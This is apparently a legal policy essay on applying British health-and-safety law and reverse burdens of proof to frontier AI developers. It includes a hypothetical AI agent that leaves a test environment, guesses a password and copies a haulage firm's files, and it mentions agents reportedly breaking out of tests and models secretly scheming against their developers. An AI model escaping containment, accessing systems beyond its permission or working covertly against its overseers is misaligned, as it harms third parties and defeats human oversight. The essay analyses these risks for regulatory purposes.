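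Australia's government plans a "Digital Duty of Care" law that would place the "onus" on AI companies to design safe products, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. Lawyers often use "onus" to mean the burden of proof, but here it seems to mean only responsibility.

### What the 1974 Act already covers

AI companies with staff in Great Britain, such as London-based Google DeepMind, already owe those staff the duties in section 2, as all employers do. The Act protects health as well as physical safety, so the duties cover people whose job is to read violent or abusive material that a model has produced, as well as electricians in a data centre. If prosecutors charged a company with failing to protect these workers, section 40 would apply.

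HSE considers that the Act applies "regardless of the technology being used", because the Act sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them. A business whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, and HSE expects it to consider cyber security threats too. HSE also regulates AI in machinery and other products for use at work, but it does not claim to be a general regulator of frontier models.

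A warehouse operator that lets an AI system steer its forklifts owes a duty to its workers and visitors. The company that supplied the forklifts may owe one under section 6, which covers articles for use at work. Section 6 less clearly covers a developer that only provides a model over the internet. The Act defines such articles in terms of plant, meaning machinery, equipment and appliances, and a court might not accept that software alone fits that definition.

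Section 3 could reach further because it protects anyone whom the employer's business may affect, wherever that person is. That is why Nelson Group Services could be tried over gas in other people's homes. If a developer in London tested an agent that got into a hospital's computers and changed patients' drug doses, the developer would have exposed those patients to a risk to their safety by the way it ran its business. Prosecutors would have a respectable case under the existing Act, and the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

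If the agent had only copied a shop's customer list, section 3 would not apply, because nobody's health or safety would have been at risk. Misuse of AI by customers is harder to classify. In *Tangerine*, Veolia argued that the danger came from someone else's driving, but this did not save it from liability, so a risk can fall within section 3 even if a stranger causes the accident. But careless driving is an ordinary hazard of roadside work, and a court might be reluctant to treat a terrorist's use of a chatbot in the same way. No reported prosecution appears to have tested the point.

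The Act is also harder to enforce when the work is done abroad. As the business committee points out, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. If staff in California had run the test that harmed the hospital's patients, a British prosecution would face serious difficulties over jurisdiction, even though the patients were in Britain.

Ministers could probably extend the rules without a new Act. Section 15 lets them make regulations to protect workers and the public from dangers that arise from work, and they have used it to require laboratories that handle genetically modified organisms to assess the risk and keep the organisms contained. Regulations on containing AI agents could follow the same pattern and apply section 40, provided they dealt with risks to health or safety. Parliament would need to pass a new Act to protect a company's data or money.

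### An agent leaves a test environment

The business committee reports that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Neither committee proposes in its summary to copy section 40, so the following case is hypothetical.

Suppose Parliament requires every frontier developer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its business does not expose other people to risks to their safety or to the security of their computers. Parliament also copies section 40 and sets an unlimited fine as the penalty for companies. A developer in London asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a simulated network. An engineer has left a connection to the internet open by mistake. The agent finds it, guesses a password and copies files from a haulage firm's server. The developer's monitoring system raises an alarm, but nobody reads it for 40 minutes.

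The developer would probably not be criminally liable under existing law. The basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at the company had either. The haulage firm could sue for negligence, but it would normally have to prove what the developer had done wrong.

Under the new duty, the prosecution would have to make the jury sure that the company was a frontier developer, that the intrusion came from its test, and that the haulage firm faced a real risk. It might prove the last two with network logs. The prosecution in *Chargot* did not have to explain why the dumper truck tipped over, and on the same reasoning this prosecutor would not have to explain why the agent left the test.

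The prosecutor probably wouldn't have to name the missing safeguard either, if the courts treated a break-in as they treat an injury. The courts might hesitate to do that, because Lord Hope was talking about people hurt at work. If the developer had stopped the agent before it entered anybody's system, the prosecutor would have to identify the risk and prove how the developer fell short, as HSE must when nobody has been injured.

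The developer would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It might rely on *Nelson* and blame the engineer, but it would need evidence that it had trained him properly and had a system for catching such mistakes. The alarm that nobody read would count against it.

The developer might also say that it could not have expected the agent to disobey its instructions. In *HTM*, the court allowed an employer to present this kind of evidence about its workers, because the likelihood of disobedience affects the size of the risk. The same reasoning applies to an agent, even though it is not an employee. After the incidents of 2026, a jury would probably think that the developer should have expected disobedience.

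The developer might do better to argue that disconnecting the test from the internet could make it less realistic, so the developer would learn less about what the agent might do after release. Under *Edwards*, a court weighs a risk against the "money, time or trouble" of averting it, and it would have to decide how to treat a precaution that makes the test safer but the released product more dangerous.

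Suppose the trial depends on a single precaution. The table shows four versions of the case, assuming the jury counts as sure only when it is at least 95% confident.

| Precaution in dispute | How likely the jury thinks it was reasonably practicable | Verdict if the prosecution carries the legal burden | Verdict if the developer carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for open connections before the test | 98% | Guilty | Guilty |
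| A switch that cuts the agent off when it contacts an outside computer | 70% | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Training the agent differently | 50% | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Having a person watch every test, day and night | 30% | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Reversing the burden changes the second and third verdicts. The second conviction is easier to defend, because the developer could have tried the switch on earlier tests and found out what it cost. In the third version, the jury doesn't know whether different training would have been practicable, and the developer may not know either.

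Trials with several possible precautions would be harder for the developer, because the prosecutor would not have to choose one and the developer would have to show that none was reasonably practicable. Suppose there are three, each 30% likely to have been reasonably practicable, independently of the others. The probability that at least one was practicable is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A jury that followed this arithmetic would convict, even though it thought each precaution was probably not reasonably practicable. In practice, the same problem, such as a shortage of skilled staff, may rule out several precautions at once, which would lower the figure.

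### What would the rule improve?

The rule would give developers a reason to keep better records. Before the test, the developer would want to write down what might go wrong, which safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected some of them. The frameworks that SB 53 requires describe a company's overall approach, so they are too general to explain why it left a particular switch out of a particular test. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That is plausible under section 40, given how the Coal Board lost *Edwards*.

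Such records also give prosecutors a list of the safeguards the developer rejected. If the prosecution carried the burden of proof, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to write down as little as possible. Unlike a safety duty alone, a reverse burden would make that advice dangerous, because the developer would need records to prove it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

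A similar rule would help a regulator that knew less than the company about how the company's agents work, because the regulator would not have to name the missing safeguard. Prosecutions would be easier to start but would still need experts. If the developer's witness said that a cut-off switch would have ruined the test, the prosecution would need somebody who could tell whether that was true. The business committee warns that the government has to assemble the right skills to manage AI safety, and it would still need those skills under a reverse burden.

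The rule should also push developers to adopt better safeguards as these become available. If a switch that is too expensive this year becomes cheap next year, the duty would then require it without Parliament amending the law. If several rivals had fitted one, a developer that had not would need a good explanation, much as the Coal Board did in *Edwards* for leaving one road unsupported when it supported others.

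Most of that pressure would come from the duty, because a prosecutor could point to the rivals' switches whoever carried the burden of proof. The reverse burden would add pressure when the comparison was inconclusive, for example because the rivals' agents worked differently and nobody could say whether their switches would have stopped this one. HSE hopes that businesses will manage AI's risks like any others as benchmarks for its use develop. Comparisons between developers should then become easier, and the burden of proof would decide fewer cases.

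None of this would happen unless somebody found out about the accident. The haulage firm might notice that a stranger had copied its files but never learn whose agent had done it. The business committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as another of its ten gaps, and Parliament would have to require such reporting before a reverse burden could do much good.

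## Where would the rule fail against catastrophic AI harm?

A rule like section 40 works best on accidents that happen often enough for people to learn what prevents them. It would be weakest against an AI disaster that killed many thousands of people, because the trial would come too late and perhaps nobody would know whether the missing safeguard would have helped. Better drafting could fix some of these faults, but for the worst harms it makes more sense for developers to prove their case to a regulator before release than to a jury afterwards.

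### Punishment comes too late

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the average cost to society of one fatal injury at work as £2,264,000, in 2025 prices. At that rate the deaths alone would cost about £226 billion, and few developers could pay a fine of that size. If a £20 billion fine would bankrupt a company, it has no more to lose from this disaster than from one a tenth as bad, so the threat of a larger fine gives it no extra reason to prevent the worse one.

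The nuclear industry has a similar problem with compensation. As Kierans and colleagues explain, a 1957 American law caps liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance the industry can buy. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it does not limit the damage an accident can do.

Parliament could partly fix this by copying section 3, which would let prosecutors act before anybody died. But under *Chargot* the prosecution must prove more when nobody has been harmed, so the reverse burden would help least while there was still time to prevent the disaster. A power to order the developer to stop would do more. Under the 1974 Act, HSE's inspectors can already order a stop to activities that risk serious injury, without waiting for a trial.

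### Was anybody exposed to a risk?

The prosecution would also have to make the jury sure that the risk was real. That would be easy after the pathogen had killed people, if investigators could trace the design to the model, but it could be very hard before then. The headmaster in *Porter* was helped by the lack of any recorded earlier accident on his steps, and the developer of a new model can nearly always say that no earlier catastrophe has been recorded.

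Expert evidence might not settle the point. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad plausible range. A regulator can still act on such estimates. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, allows precautions where there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, "even if the likelihood of harm is remote". But evidence that justifies precautions will not always be enough to make a jury sure.

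Parliament could fix much of this by basing the offence on something easier to measure than the chance of a disaster. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold at a model that is "substantially more useful" to a malicious user than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. A statute could forbid developers to release such a model without specified safeguards, and the prosecution could then rely on test results. But Parliament might set the threshold in the wrong place and punish a developer whose model endangered nobody.

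Parliament could instead presume that any very capable model exposes the public to a risk, and let the developer disprove it. That would add a second reverse burden. The prosecution would have almost nothing left to prove, which was Judge Robertshaw's complaint about section 40 in *Klockner Moeller*.

### Developers and evidence abroad

HSE describes its job as protecting people from the dangers of work activities in Great Britain, but most leading developers do their most important work elsewhere. Parliament could make it an offence to endanger people in Britain from abroad, but it could not make a company in California hand over its test records or send its directors to London for trial.

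The reverse burden would help a little if a foreign developer with a British branch defended the case, because the developer would struggle to prove that it had done enough while keeping its records in its home country. But the prosecution would still have to prove the exposure to risk, and much of the evidence for that might be in the same records.

A condition on access to the British market would be easier to enforce. A developer would have to supply its evidence before selling to British customers, and the regulator could refuse permission without it. Some companies might stay out of Britain rather than comply, which is the Business Secretary's worry. The condition would also not cover a model that a foreign company used only internally, or one that a British user could download from a server abroad. Other governments would have to control those. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA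 for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal, combines national regulation with international institutions modelled on those for nuclear technology.

### Nothing to compare the developer with

When HSE decides whether a business has done enough, it starts from established good practice. If a factory's machine has the guard that such machines normally have, the decision is usually straightforward. It is much harder if good practice does not exist or is out of date.

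Frontier AI is in roughly that position. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to policymakers on the assumptions that many safety practices are still at an early stage and that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that engineers in other industries can work out what a system needs from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI still lacks.

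A court can find a company at fault even if its rivals were no better. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many other tugs had none either, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one, so the tug had fallen below the required standard. A developer could likewise be guilty of omitting a safeguard that nobody in the industry used. But everyone knew what a radio did, whereas a developer may be the first to consider a safeguard and may have little idea whether it works.

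Parliament could write detailed rules so that developers knew what to do, but Schuett and colleagues point out that such rules soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding rules as regulators learn. That is sensible for a regulator but awkward for a criminal court, which would have to apply the principles while they were least clear. Parliament could reduce the unfairness to defendants by delaying the reverse burden until the regulator had approved a code of practice.

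### Sentences to match the harm

After a disaster on this scale, a maximum of two years in prison would look far too low to most people. A legislature that had catastrophes in mind from the start might choose ten years or life. Under *Johnstone*, the case for a reverse burden would then have to be stronger. *Lambert* would count against a government defending a legal burden on somebody who faced a life sentence, and *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, *Chargot* and *AH Ltd* would not help it much, because none of them dealt with a maximum above two years.

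Parliament could fix this by adopting Libman's proposal that the prosecution should prove a guilty mind whenever it seeks a prison sentence. Here that could mean proving that the individual knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. Companies, which would face only fines, would still bear the reverse burden. Parliament would also have to stop prosecutors from relying on the company's reverse burden when charging its directors.

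Guilty individuals would sometimes escape conviction because recklessness is hard to prove. Prosecutors would often have to settle for fining the company, which is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. That is still better than imprisoning someone for life when the jury is undecided about their guilt.

### Would staff write down their fears?

If an engineer writes "I'd put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100", a prosecutor could later use it as strong evidence against the company. To avoid this, the company might tell staff to keep numbers out of their emails, or not run a test that could produce a worrying result. The reverse burden gives the company a reason to keep records, but it may want only those that help its defence.

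It is uncertain how common this would be. Kierans and colleagues base their case for good records partly on research on nuclear operators, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers. That research is encouraging for companies, but it may not reassure an engineer who could go to prison.

Raman and colleagues would not treat every detectable increase in a dangerous capability as intolerable, because they do not want rules to discourage developers from honest measurements that detect small increases. A statute could follow that advice and also bar prosecutors from using a voluntary near-miss report against the person who made it, much as they cannot use a compelled answer now. The protection should not cover the underlying test records, or a company could shield its most damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

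### A £50 million safeguard

Even with all these fixes, the jury would still have to decide whether a safeguard was reasonably practicable, and for a catastrophe the cost-benefit calculation can produce almost any result. Suppose a £50 million safeguard lowers the probability of an event that would kill 100,000 people by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000). It would prevent ten deaths on average. At an illustrative £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £20 million, so the safeguard costs 2.5 times what it is worth.

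The table repeats the calculation for a much larger and a much smaller reduction. The last column uses HSE's current figure instead of the round £2 million.

| Reduction in the chance of the event | Lives saved on average | Benefit at £2 million a life | Cost divided by benefit | The same ratio at £2,264,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | £2 billion | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | £20 million | 2.5 | 2.2 |
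| 1 in a million | 0.1 | £200,000 | 250 | 221 |

The courts have never fixed a ratio for gross disproportion. HSE has no formula either, and is reviewing its older guidance for inspectors on these decisions. Its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb from the 1987 Sizewell B power station inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The choice between 2 and 10 changes the result only in the middle row, where a factor of 2 would excuse the developer but a factor of 10 would not.

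With a factor of 10, the developer must buy the safeguard if it lowers the chance of the event by at least 1 in 40,000, the point at which the cost is exactly ten times the benefit. Suppose one credible expert says the reduction is 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million. Nobody has seen such an event, the laboratory tests fit both views, and the jury cannot choose between them. The jury must then acquit if the prosecution carries the legal burden, but convict on the same evidence if the developer carries it.

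HSE advises businesses to vary the assumptions in such a calculation, particularly if they use it to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. Here, doing so would move the ratio from 0.025 to 250, a ten-thousandfold range. Valuing a life at slightly more than £2 million would change the ratio very little by comparison.

Jurors could instead average the possibilities rather than pick one expert. If they gave equal weight to all three rows of the table, the average reduction would be about 1 in 300 and the ratio about 0.07, so the developer plainly should have bought the safeguard. Most of that result comes from the top row. Even a 1% chance that the reduction is 1 in 100 adds as much to the average as the certainty that it is 1 in 10,000. In *Edwards* the owner had to weigh the risk before the accident, so averaging the possibilities the developer could have known about at the time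 is arguably closer to the legal test than looking for a single true figure.

But averaging needs weights, and the weights may also be guesses. It also gives anybody who can name a large enough disaster great influence over the result. Feakins and colleagues note that if an existential catastrophe has any chance of happening, its severity seems infinite. They think the British test of gross disproportion eases this problem, but it does so only if somebody can put an upper limit on the severity. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to any reduction in its probability, so the test requires every safeguard that reduces that probability at all.

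The burden of proof therefore decides the case whenever the jury cannot determine the true figure. This is a merit in a rule about taking precautions. A developer that cannot tell whether a £50 million safeguard would save a thousand lives or a tenth of a life should usually buy it, or wait until it knows more. HSE follows much the same policy, since *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible.

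Section 40's reverse burden would be a flawed basis for conviction when no one knew whether the developer could reasonably have done more, because a guilty verdict would treat the developer as having been able to do more. An offence of releasing an inadequately tested model would fit the developer's fault better.

### Proof before release

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release can take precautions without waiting for an accident or accusing anybody of a crime. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives an example from nuclear power. HSE's inspectors would never have licensed the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions a loss of liquid coolant could speed up the nuclear reaction.

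Companies in hazardous industries usually set out their evidence in a safety case, a document arguing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and regulations of 1992 require offshore oil and gas operators to produce them. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says HSE staff expect a business to demonstrate that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable if good practice is not yet established or a disaster is possible. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. A burden of proof like section 40's can therefore apply before a disaster as well as after one.

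Most recent proposals for AI say the developer should carry the burden of proof. Raman and colleagues want governments to decide how much risk is tolerable and developers to demonstrate that their models stay within that limit. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that third parties should set such limits. They would have the companies that build the models, rather than the businesses that use them, estimate catastrophic risk.

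Raman and colleagues' advice on testing shows how a regulator might decide who bears the uncertainty in a test result. Suppose regulators would tolerate a model that made a novice's attempt to build a weapon up to 10% more likely to succeed. Tests suggest an increase of 8%, but the plausible range runs from 2% to 14%. The model passes if the regulator uses the 8% estimate and fails if the regulator uses the top of the range. Using the top of the range makes the developer bear the uncertainty, as section 40 would. But when the range crosses the limit, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger test to narrow it. A regulator can wait for the results of that test, whereas a jury has to decide on the evidence it has.

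Approval before release could still come too late, because a model might escape or help its developer build something more dangerous while it was still inside the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting oversight earlier. At first, companies would notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case for each run, and eventually they might need permission, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The proposal says that sharing a risk assessment would add little to the planning that companies already do. That is plausible for a notification, but waiting for permission could delay a developer by months.

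A safety case also covers only the use it describes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a 2026 paper, examines Google DeepMind's case that scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, could not cause severe harm. The case applied to use inside Google and assumed oversight that Google provided. A robot maker that buys the model does not get that oversight, so it cannot simply rely on the same argument. The paper recommends that developers give customers safety evidence to use in their own safety cases, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries.

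A developer might also depart from its safety case once it had permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives some reasons: the promised monitoring may be expensive or technically difficult, and the company may see a profitable use that the case does not cover. Somebody would therefore have to keep checking the developer after release.

Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that much of the work on frontier safety cases concentrates on testing the finished model. They compare this with calling an aeroplane safe because it did not crash in tests. Engineers call it safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. A safety case written at the end can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. A regulator without the expertise to challenge the document would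 add little except delay.

*Davies* neither supports nor limits a requirement of this kind, because it concerned defendants in criminal trials, and a developer applying for approval is not on trial. A developer that was refused approval could complain that the regulator had acted unfairly or irrationally, but it could not rely on the presumption of innocence.

For the same reason, a government could not cite *Davies* as authority for requiring approval before release. The court did not consider whether the state should hold back a product that may turn out to be harmless. That depends on how bad the harm could be, whether anybody could undo it, what people would lose from the delay and whether the regulator could judge the evidence.

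Article 6(2) would matter again if Parliament made it a crime to release a model without approval. But the prosecution could prove the release, and the regulator's records would show whether it had approved the model. Neither side would have to prove what was reasonably practicable. Parliament could therefore set a long prison sentence for a deliberate breach without asking jurors to convict someone they thought might be innocent.
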